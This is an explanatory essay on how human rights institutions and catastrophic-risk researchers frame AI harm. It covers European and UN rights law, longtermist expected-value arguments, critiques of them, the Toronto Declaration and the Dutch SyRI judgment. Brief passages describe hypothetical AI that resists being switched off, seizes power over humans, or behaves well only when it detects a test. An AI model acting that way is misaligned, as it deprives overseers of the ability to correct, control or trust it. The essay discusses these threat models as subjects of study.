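# How Human Rights Institutions and Catastrophic Risk Researchers Came to Describe AI Harm Differently

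## Human rights law, catastrophic risk and the institutions behind them

Human rights institutions and catastrophic risk researchers have both done much to shape how governments describe the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Human rights institutions, among them the Council of Europe, the United Nations human rights bodies and campaign groups such as Amnesty International and Access Now, describe it as interference with legally protected rights. In this rights-based account, an identifiable person has suffered a wrong, a state or company must answer for it, and the victim can claim a remedy. In the catastrophic-risk account, researchers describe AI harm as the chance of very large losses, up to human extinction or the end of human control over the future.

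The two accounts can rank the same systems in opposite order. When a police camera mistakes a passer-by for a wanted man, a human rights lawyer sees a clear wrong, but a researcher who worries about engineered pandemics sees a small matter. The researcher would be far more worried by a model that could help someone engineer a pandemic, even if it has hurt nobody so far, while the lawyer would not yet have a victim to represent.

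### What a human right is in law

The rights-based account is much older and has courts, procedures and a settled vocabulary. In law, a human right is a relation between a rights holder, who is an individual person, and a duty holder, which is primarily the state. The main global treaty on civil liberties is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty and hears complaints from individuals. *General comment No. 31* (2004) sets out the committee's interpretation of states' obligations under the treaty. States owe these obligations to everyone within their territory or power, citizens or not. Any branch or level of government can put the state in breach, so a ministry cannot excuse itself by blaming a court or a city council.

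States have a negative obligation not to violate a right and a positive obligation to act to protect it, including from private people and firms. The Covenant does not bind companies directly, but the Committee wrote that a state can violate the Covenant by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent, punish, investigate or redress the harm a company causes.

European law works in much the same way. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a case-law digest that the Court's registry keeps up to date, gives the example of *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a case about the covert filming of a naked child. The Court held that Sweden had violated the right to private life because no Swedish statute clearly made the act a crime.

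Most rights have limits, and much of human rights practice involves testing whether a state has stayed within them. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life, family life, home and correspondence. Once an applicant shows that a public authority has interfered with one of these, the government must justify the interference in three steps.

The government must show that the interference had a basis in law, and that the law was clear, accessible and foreseeable in its effects, with safeguards against abuse. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russian rules on biometric data, including facial recognition, met this standard, since they appeared to allow such processing in connection with any kind of court proceedings. If a government fails to meet the standard, it loses the case and the Court need not examine the interference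 further.

The next requirement is a legitimate aim from a closed list that includes national security, public safety, the economic wellbeing of the country and the rights of others. The list is broad, and governments seldom fail this requirement.

The last step, deciding whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", is usually the hardest. The interference must meet a "pressing social need", which requires more than being useful or desirable, and it must be proportionate to its aim. The Court leaves national authorities some latitude in judging this, called the "margin of appreciation". The margin narrows when something central to a person's existence or identity is at stake and widens where European states disagree on a moral question. The UN Human Rights Committee reads the Covenant as also requiring necessity and proportionality, and as forbidding any restriction that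 destroys the essence of a right.

If the state cannot justify its conduct, it owes the victim a remedy, meaning a way to complain, stop the wrong and obtain compensation. Depending on the case, the Committee also expects restitution, rehabilitation, a public apology or a change in the law. It treats a failure to investigate as a possible breach in its own right. It also often asks the state to take steps to prevent similar violations against others.

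### Companies and the Guiding Principles

Human rights law is addressed to states, but private companies build most of the AI systems in dispute. The usual answer is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They rest on three pillars: the state's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims.

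States have a "duty" to protect human rights, meaning that they must do so, while companies have a "responsibility" to respect them, meaning that they should. To meet this responsibility, a company should publish a human rights policy, help to repair any harm it causes or contributes to, and carry out what the Guiding Principles call human rights due diligence. This involves assessing its actual and potential effects on people, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked and reporting publicly. The first step is an impact assessment, a structured study, made before or during use, of whom a system may harm and how badly. It aims to understand "the specific impacts on specific people", and the company should consult those people directly. An ordinary corporate risk register lists dangers to the firm, but an impact assessment has to list dangers the firm creates for others, with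 more effort devoted to more severe harms.

Nobody can sue on the Principles alone. The text disclaims any intention to create new obligations in international law, and it separates the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which it leaves largely to national law. A company that ignores the Principles may lose contracts or damage its reputation, but it does not breach a treaty. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany (2025) calls the framework "arguably, under-effective". He finds that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies that don't specify which rights apply to which product, and that these companies tend not to provide an independent body to hear complaints. Earlier, *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), from IHRB, a think tank on business and human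 rights, called it "a real oversight" that the human rights framework had featured so little in state and business initiatives on AI.

The Principles have more force where the state is the customer. A government that hires a company to deliver a public service keeps all its human rights obligations. It should write its expectations into the contract and be able to monitor the work. This is probably the most useful passage in the document for AI in public administration, because courts can still hold the state to its obligations when a company does the work.

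### Who does what

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, with which it is easily confused, and from the similarly named European Council, where the leaders of the EU's 27 states meet. It expelled Russia in March 2022. Anyone in its member states can, as a last resort, take a case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state concerned. The member states' foreign ministers, sitting as the Committee of Ministers, make the organisation's main decisions and supervise whether governments carry out the court's judgments. The organisation also writes treaties. By its own count it has produced more than 200, including one on AI.

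The United Nations relies more on discussion and less on compulsion. The Human Rights Council, which is distinct from the Human Rights Committee described above, has 47 member states. The General Assembly elects them by secret ballot under the resolution that created the Council (UN General Assembly, *Human Rights Council*). The Council reviews the human rights record of every UN member and can authorise commissions of inquiry (United Nations in Indonesia, *United Nations Human Rights Council*), but its decisions are not legally binding. The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights provides the Council's secretariat (OHCHR, 2018). It also advises governments and companies, and the High Commissioner speaks publicly as the UN's senior human rights official.

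Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Council appoints to follow one theme or one country each. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026), they visit states that invite them, send governments letters about alleged violations and report to the Council every year. They are not UN staff and draw no UN salary. GAO's *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a February 2025 review by the US Congress's audit office, reported 46 thematic and 14 country mandates as of November 2024. The UN's regular budget is meant to pay for some staff and two ten-day visits a year, and many rapporteurs seek further support from foundations and universities. Because they are independent, rapporteurs can say things that a body of 47 governments would take years to agree on, but a rapporteur's call for a ban does not commit any state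 or the UN.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, and laws that use the term set the threshold in deaths or monetary damage. AI could cause such harm through misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

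The people who study these risks work in university centres such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, in the safety teams of AI companies and, since 2023, in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They exert influence through research, tests of new models, company policies and advice to ministers, but they have no court or complaints procedure.

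The vocabularies of human rights and catastrophic risk do mix. In September 2026 the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, warned that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, as reported in Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026). A week later he wrote to governments and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He called on states and the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to act urgently.

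### One system, described twice

Suppose a national welfare agency licenses a general-purpose language model, which the developer also sells to banks, hospitals and software firms. The model reads benefit claims, compares them with tax and bank records and recommends whether to pay. An official signs off each recommendation, usually in under a minute. One claimant, a cleaner with three part-time employers, loses her housing benefit because the model counted a month's wages twice.

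A human rights lawyer starts with what happened to the cleaner. The agency searched her private records and mistakenly took away money she needs for rent. If such mistakes fall mainly on migrants, there is also a discrimination claim. Iverna McGowan of the High Commissioner's office describes similar risks in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. She warns that automated eligibility systems can exclude vulnerable groups, increase surveillance and produce inaccurate decisions with serious consequences.

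The state is responsible for the agency's actions, whatever the contract says, and the developer has a softer responsibility under the Guiding Principles. The lawyer would then go through the three steps, first asking whether any law clearly allowed a machine to compare claims with bank records. Saving public money will be accepted as an aim, but the lawyer would still ask whether the agency needed this much data and whether a one-minute human check was enough of a safeguard. The claimant's file and the system's logs may be all the evidence the case requires. The claimant wins if the agency restores her benefit with arrears, finds the other people it has wronged, and fixes or withdraws the system.

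All this depends on her finding out. McGowan points out that people who do not know AI played a part in a decision may not think to challenge it. Shany goes further, arguing that many harms from AI are so dispersed and hard to see that enforcement through individual victims is "largely ineffective". If the model underpaid half a million people by four euros each, quite possibly nobody would complain.

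A catastrophic risk researcher begins with the model. The cleaner's loss is real, but the agency can repay it. The researcher wants to know what the same model could do with different users or wider permissions. It might help an intruder bring down the national payment system or a novice culture a pathogen. It might behave well only when it detects a test, or become impossible to switch off once a dozen ministries depend on it. The possible victims are everybody, including people not yet born, and the most important actor is the developer before release, overseen by governments. The researcher has to rely on test results and reasoned argument about how the system might fail, because waiting for a victim may mean acting too late, when there may be no survivors to seek a remedy or no working court to grant one.

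The catastrophic risk account offers little to the cleaner, and its success is also hard to recognize, because a disaster that was prevented looks the same from outside as a danger that never existed. Some precautions would serve both accounts, though. A full log of what the model did would help the lawyer prove a wrong and the researcher spot a warning sign, and both would want a tested way to turn the model off.

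| Question | Rights-based account | Catastrophic-risk account |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm? | Unjustified interference with a protected right, here privacy and equal treatment | A chance of very large loss from the model, in this agency or anywhere else |
| Who suffers it? | The cleaner and other identifiable claimants | Potentially everyone, future people included |
| Who must act? | The state, through its agency; the developer in a weaker sense | The developer before release, and governments that can regulate it |
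| What evidence suffices? | Her file, the logs, a pattern of similar errors | Test results, capability trends, reasoned failure scenarios |
| What does success look like? | Benefit restored, others compensated, system corrected or withdrawn | No catastrophe, and a model that people can still correct or stop |

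## How existential risk became a way to describe AI harm

The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), written while he was a philosopher at Yale. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Among the ways humanity might end suddenly, he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) roughly fourth in likelihood, after nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

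Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would harm each person). He added probability as a third dimension.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's "terminal" column includes lifetime imprisonment and permanent enslavement as well as death. On this grid, a night in a cell after a face recognition error is personal and endurable, so it belongs in the mildest box. Genocide, about the gravest crime in international law, is still one step short of the worst. Bostrom called the world wars and the Black Death tragic for the people they struck, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. Under human rights law,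 a violation is no less serious because billions of other people were unaffected.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added future generations to the grid. He borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all future human history. On this view, most of the loss from extinction is the lives of people who would have been born later.

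Bostrom also wrote in the 2013 paper that it might be very desirable for people to change themselves into something else, so he was not trying to protect the human species as such. But he would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived on forever without ever coming close to the limits of technology. One of his examples was a stable world government that blocks further technological change. It is hard to see whose rights such a government would violate merely by doing that.

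AI became central to discussions of existential risk with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, summarises the worry that he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out. Once people build a machine as capable as a human, it could design better versions of itself and quickly become superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it could pursue them more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to take over and to eliminate or permanently suppress human beings, and it would probably succeed. It could do this without malice, and in Bostrom's toy example the machine's aim is just to make paperclips.

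In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, about ten of those percentage points come from AI and three from engineered pandemics. Ord explained the AI figure in episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future, which multiplies to 10%.

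Almost four years after *The Precipice* came out, Ord conceded in *The Precipice Revisited* that the book's main AI scenario did not directly apply to language models. He had been thinking of game-playing systems, which pursue victory against all resistance and have no information about human values. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human moral judgement, and the difficulty is getting them to act on it. Ord expected people to build powerful agents out of language models. Companies have since done so, and the older scenario has regained some of its relevance.

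### Counting the living, then the unborn

Longtermism is the view that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin roughly a hundred years from now.

Greaves and MacAskill base their case on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a measure lowers the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, it saves an expected 80 lives among the 8 billion people alive today. Counting future people makes the figure much larger. In an example from Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, gives an expected 100 trillion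 future people. The same reduction in risk then saves an expected one million lives. Greaves and MacAskill themselves favour an estimate of 10²⁴ future people, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines. On that estimate, the reduction saves an expected ten quadrillion lives.

The cut in risk was the same each time, and only the number of people counted changed. Counting more people makes present harms look small. If a faulty model underpaid half a million benefit claimants, treating each case as a death would be an absurd exaggeration. Yet even with that exaggeration and the lower estimate of 100 trillion people, lowering extinction risk by half a millionth of a percentage point would do as much good as preventing all the underpayments.

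The step also depends on the moral premise that a life that may never begin counts as much as one already under way. Many people reject this. They care about making lives good but see no loss if someone who would have been happy never exists. Thornley notes that extinction would be much less bad on this view. Greaves and MacAskill would still give priority to AI, since a badly designed superintelligence could also spoil the lives of people who will exist in any case.

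For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that carefully spending $1 billion would prevent it one time in a hundred, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. Their benchmark for helping people today is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000. The calculation below for people alive today uses these figures and assumes that the catastrophe would kill all of them.

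| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| AI safety, counting 8 billion living people | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| AI safety, counting 100 trillion future people | 1 billion | $1 |
| AI safety, counting 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁹ | Far below one cent |

If only people alive today count, saving a life through AI safety costs about three times as much as saving one with bednets. That would still be a bargain for a rich state, since the US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $10 million. The result also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. With Ord's 10% in place of 0.1%, the cost falls to $125 per living person saved, about a thirtieth of the cost with bednets. The two cost the same at a probability of about 0.3%.

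The argument from living people does not depend on longtermism. It requires a probability of catastrophe that is not minuscule and some reason to think that spending can lower it. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if there is a moral reason to prevent a disaster that would kill a few people, and a stronger one to prevent a disaster that would kill many, there is presumably an even stronger one to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone. The potential victims in this version are alive and hold rights now, which makes it much closer to the rights-based account than the longtermist argument is.

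### Donors, institutes and the use of probabilities

The field began with a small group. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* records that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study these dangers. Greaves led a second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, from 2017. Ord and MacAskill had meanwhile helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Some prominent machine-learning researchers, including Russell and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, shared the worry early on.

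For years, most of the money for AI safety research came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that it was the only major foundation with advanced AI as a key focus, and that as of 2020 it spent under $30 million a year on this area. In 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp. Citing an overview from 2023, it put the foundation's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Companies and governments later began funding research too. OpenAI has offered grants for research on controlling superhuman systems since 2023, and in July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an international coalition to fund similar work.

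Some of the money went into placing people in government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who led the Senate's AI forums in 2023. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. The placement shows access, but they do not show that it changed any decision.

Open Philanthropy's origins help explain why researchers in the field describe risk in probabilities. It grew out of GiveWell, which compares charities by what it costs them to save a life. A funder who wants to compare AI research with bednets has to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ord could reason that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe out humanity this century because our species has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. There is no such record for superintelligence, so researchers asked experts for their opinion.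 Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5%.

Bostrom had offered a philosophical justification for such guesses in 2002. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. In the same paper, he wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, and he called this a subjective opinion. Such estimates probably also helped people with little else in common talk to each other, since a philosopher, an engineer and a grant-maker can all debate whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

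### AlgorithmWatch's objections and the replies

Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They object to the reasoning longtermists build on these views, and to the attention that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level abilities, gets while existing systems go ungoverned.

They first criticize technological determinism. They argue that much of the debate treats the speculative forecast that AGI will arrive as a fixed condition for policy, so governments ask how to align AGI with human values when they should ask which systems their citizens want, who should build them and under what constraints. Bostrom's 2002 paper is open to this charge. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and he wrote that we would have to face the dangers of superintelligence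 at some point "no matter what". He recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come before weapons.

Others in the field believe that people can stop AI development. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three influential texts on AI risk. In one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group that warns of extinction, calls for an "off switch" and for international action to halt or strictly regulate AI development. These demands would make little sense if the institute thought superintelligence was inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless find some determinism on all sides, including among critics of present harms, some of whom describe injustice as so deeply built into AI that regulation looks futile.

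The charge of false precision is stronger. Expected-value theory works best with frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads, whereas probabilities of AI catastrophe are opinions about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues argue that multiplying such an opinion by a practically infinite future makes it possible to dismiss any concern about the living. They also suspect that the approach favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and the world might then be unable to deal with a threat to its existence. They consider this path about as plausible as a misaligned AI, though they admit that the claim of bias needs empirical research. Since the early 2020s, other researchers have studied such slow, accumulative routes to catastrophe.

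Bostrom agrees that no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities to the most speculative risks, but he denies that this makes them negligible. If you cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty. Uncertainty can also raise a risk, because when an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that it contains a serious mistake is probably much larger.

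Greaves and MacAskill write that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is, and they list their own figures for it among the weakest points of their case. Another weak point is what philosophers call fanaticism. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people has a thousand times the expected value of saving a thousand people for certain, but anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that their argument survives this problem, partly because people sensibly wear seat belts to guard against risks no larger than one in 100,000. They are less sure about a single donor, whose $10,000 might shift the odds by one in ten billion.

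AlgorithmWatch seems to have the stronger argument about precision. Every AI figure in the table depends on the assumption that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred, which has very little support. But the same ignorance makes it hard to dismiss the danger. If only living people count, the case for AI safety over bednets depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 0.3%, and nobody has a method that could distinguish 0.3% from 3%.

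The longtermist texts do cover part of the omitted path through failing institutions. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses AI to police the population, makes rebellion impossible and then hands power to a machine with his own ideology. They treat this as comparable to extinction. In their version, though, rights collapse because someone already has superintelligence. They don't describe the slower decline, through many smaller violations, that worries AlgorithmWatch.

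Loi and colleagues also argue that a policy against extinction only looks neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the arithmetic behind the policy gives weight to what can be counted and little to dignity or justice. They say the focus on extinction also lets politicians avoid disputes over who gains and who loses from AI, and suits technology companies because a remote catastrophe does not threaten this year's profits. A similar complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, had become a public quarrel after the open letters of 2023.

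Bostrom's 2013 paper also gives reasons for reducing existential risk that don't depend on arithmetic. He suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that most of the world's population would probably favour reducing the risk after proper deliberation. But he concedes that moral theories differ on how much priority this deserves, which is what AlgorithmWatch disputes. Longtermists also disagree among themselves about priority. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, rejects that rule, arguing that many other ways to improve the far future are about as valuable. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that it is not, under standard population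 models.

The point about company profits is harder to reconcile with the institute's call to halt development, since a halt would cost AI companies a great deal of money. Ord also complains that corporate partners have pushed once cautious laboratories to release products quickly.

Loi and colleagues' deepest objection is that when longtermists weigh harms against benefits, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They prefer the view, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, that rights are side constraints, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. As long as longtermists weigh rights against benefits, Loi and colleagues write, "one framework is designed to override the other".

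Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do applies only where an action breaks no serious side constraint and asks for a fairly small personal sacrifice. They allow that some acts, perhaps including torture, may be forbidden whatever the stakes. They also say that the good results of the French Revolution would not justify the guillotine. They think constraints that serious are close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to reach a similar result. Human rights law is fairly close to this position, since it bans torture without exception but lets states justify limits on privacy.

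Some texts in the field are less careful. In 2002 Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy humanity, and persuasion had failed, other states would have to use force, even pre-emptively. The usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty would be "overridden". He added that the force should be no greater than necessary and that it might be right to compensate the country's people. Philosophers dispute how far high stakes can weaken moral constraints. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate rights-based ethics already permits breaking even the most serious constraints when enough is at stake. But in *Staking our future*, Andreas Mogensen finds strong grounds to reject the principle that constraints become insignificant when the stakes are high.

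Even if every longtermist accepted side constraints, a conflict over resources would remain. Side constraints only limit what a government may do to people, whereas human rights law also imposes positive obligations, which cost money to meet. Greaves and MacAskill admit that dividing a society's resources between the near and the far future is a less clear case than a donor's choice of charity, but they still see no serious constraint on it. A human rights lawyer would see one, because a state that closed the office handling complaints about wrongly stopped benefits and spent the savings on AI safety could breach its duty to provide a remedy, even though it had tortured nobody.

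## How UN experts and campaigners came to treat AI as a human rights matter

Wrongly stopped welfare benefits were among the first AI problems that human rights lawyers took up. The lawyers came to AI from older work on surveillance and discrimination, which did not involve superintelligence. The UN High Commissioner's first report on privacy in the digital age, in 2014, dealt with government surveillance, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, which tracks digital policy. A few years later, police forces, employers and welfare offices were buying machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Evidence was growing that some of these systems treated certain groups worse than others, and the Council of Europe had begun its own studies. In May 2018, two campaign groups set out what they thought existing human rights law required.

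### The Toronto Declaration

Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration. According to Access Now (2018), a committee of activists and academics worked on the text, and more than 30 experts took part in a final day of live drafting just before its launch at the RightsCon conference in Toronto. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it immediately. The declaration focuses on the rights named in its subtitle, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, and addresses other rights only briefly.

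The drafters took their definition of discrimination from the UN Human Rights Committee. It covers any distinction based on race, sex, religion or a similar status that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A bank's software can turn down more women than men even if nobody at the bank dislikes women, and because the definition includes effects, a claimant does not have to show that anybody did.

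Much of what the drafters asked of states concerns how governments buy and run software. A ministry should check a system for discrimination before acquiring it, where possible, and keep testing it in use. It should tell the public where it uses machine learning and how the system reaches its decisions. For high-risk purposes, it should not use a "black box", meaning a system too opaque to allow accountability. States should also pass binding laws against discrimination by private firms.

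The drafters adapted the Guiding Principles' due diligence for companies to software. They said developers should look for indirect as well as direct discrimination, consult the groups a system may affect, and submit systems that pose a significant risk to outside auditors. If a system might discriminate, developers may have to publish technical details, including samples of the training data. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they should not deploy the system in that setting. People whom a system has treated unfairly should be told about it and how to challenge the result.

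By 2018 companies and institutes had published many sets of principles for ethical AI. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) recalls an "explosion of toothless" guidelines that year, to which the Toronto Declaration was a response. A company that writes its own principles can choose which values to include, and nobody can make it keep them. Human rights law has agreed definitions, applies everywhere and gives victims a claim to a remedy. *The Toronto Declaration* made this case in milder terms, which later softened further. At its launch, it described the "ethics" discourse as gaining ground, with the word in quotation marks. The current version drops the quotation marks and expresses a wish to complement the existing work.

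They cite the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published in 2017. A footnote lists the principles among texts that raised awareness of discrimination. They barely address discrimination, but one of them calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". The two sides do not yet seem to have been in conflict, perhaps because neither had read the other's work very closely.

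The launch announcement described human rights law as an ethics framework that is "legally binding". This is true for states that have ratified the treaties, but not for companies. The Declaration binds nobody and is as voluntary as the guidelines it was meant to improve on. Its advantage was that lawyers could take many of its demands on states to an existing court. A group of Dutch organisations had brought such a case seven weeks before the launch.

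### Speech, welfare and race

Meanwhile, three UN special rapporteurs, all law professors, examined how AI affected the rights they had been appointed to monitor. David Kaye, the rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported to the General Assembly in 2018 on the systems that rank posts, target advertising and remove content online. He found that automated removal handles context poorly, and that users often do not know a machine made the decision, which makes it hard to appeal. He wanted companies to assess the effects on human rights in advance and let outsiders audit their systems. Like the Toronto drafters, he thought ethics was useful for working through hard cases but could not replace law.

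International law lets states restrict what people say, on strict conditions, but it allows no interference with the opinions they hold. Kaye suggested that if a hidden ranking system shapes what people believe, it may interfere with a right that no public interest can outweigh. He treated this as a new and open question, since all media influence opinion and nobody has settled how much influence counts as interference.

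In 2019 Philip Alston, the rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote about the "digital welfare state", in which governments use data and automation to decide who gets help and to watch those who receive it. He found that these systems, which governments presented as a way to save money and serve people better, often came with smaller budgets, narrower eligibility and harsher sanctions, and that people without internet access or digital skills could lose their benefits altogether. He described big technology companies as working in an almost human rights-free zone, and he warned of a "digital welfare dystopia". Much of his criticism would apply even to a system that made no errors. One that correctly identified every overpayment would still have troubled him if its purpose was to make poor people's lives harder.

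In a 2020 report to the Human Rights Council, Tendayi Achiume, the rapporteur on racism, argued that states could not meet their obligations by treating technology as neutral and removing race from the data. For example, if a police force trains a model on its past arrests, the model's predictions are likely to direct officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled, even if the data don't include race. Achiume wanted states to address these structural effects as well as deliberate racism, and to ban a technology where necessary.

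Unlike these reports, the Dutch lawsuit could compel a government to act, and Alston sent the judges a brief in support of the claimants.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in one neighbourhood. They sent their records to a processing agency, which replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and checked the records against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable signs. If a score reached a fixed threshold, the agency restored the name and passed the file to government analysts, who removed false matches. The minister then issued a "risk report" on the people who remained.

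A risk report marked someone as worth investigating. It did not prove fraud, and officials could not impose a penalty based on it alone. But it could stay on a register for two years, police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions and fines. The Hague District Court remarked in its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), that it was hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process.

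The claimants were civil rights groups, supported by the country's trade union confederation. Two authors also sued in their own names, but the court declared their claims inadmissible, which left no individual claimants. The groups relied mainly on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges did not decide whether the SyRI law was clear and foreseeable enough, one of the three steps in an Article 8 case, because they thought it would fail on necessity anyway. The law's aim was not in dispute, since preventing fraud serves the country's economic wellbeing. The judges also accepted that there was a pressing social need. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results, but the court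 held that the state did not have to prove in advance that such a system works. A commentary on OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, called the finding of a pressing need somewhat disappointing.

The remaining issue was proportionality, which here meant a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's lives. The government lost on this issue, chiefly because it had kept the risk model secret. It feared that people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs, and had disclosed only a few examples, such as someone who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time. Its lawyers described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. They also could not see how a citizen might contest a risk report without knowing what it was based on.

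The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court did not think this unlawful in itself, but with so much data there was a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. Human analysts checked the results, but their method was secret too.

No one independent reviewed a project before it began. Each public body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one data protection assessment for the whole law, before the EU's current privacy rules applied. It could not explain why it had not assessed each project separately, even though there had been only five since the law took effect.

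The judges ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the claimant groups and the people they represented, but refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy all the data it had collected. The government did not appeal. In a UN statement reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston called the ruling "a clear victory" and said courts had rarely stopped welfare authorities from using digital technology in this way.

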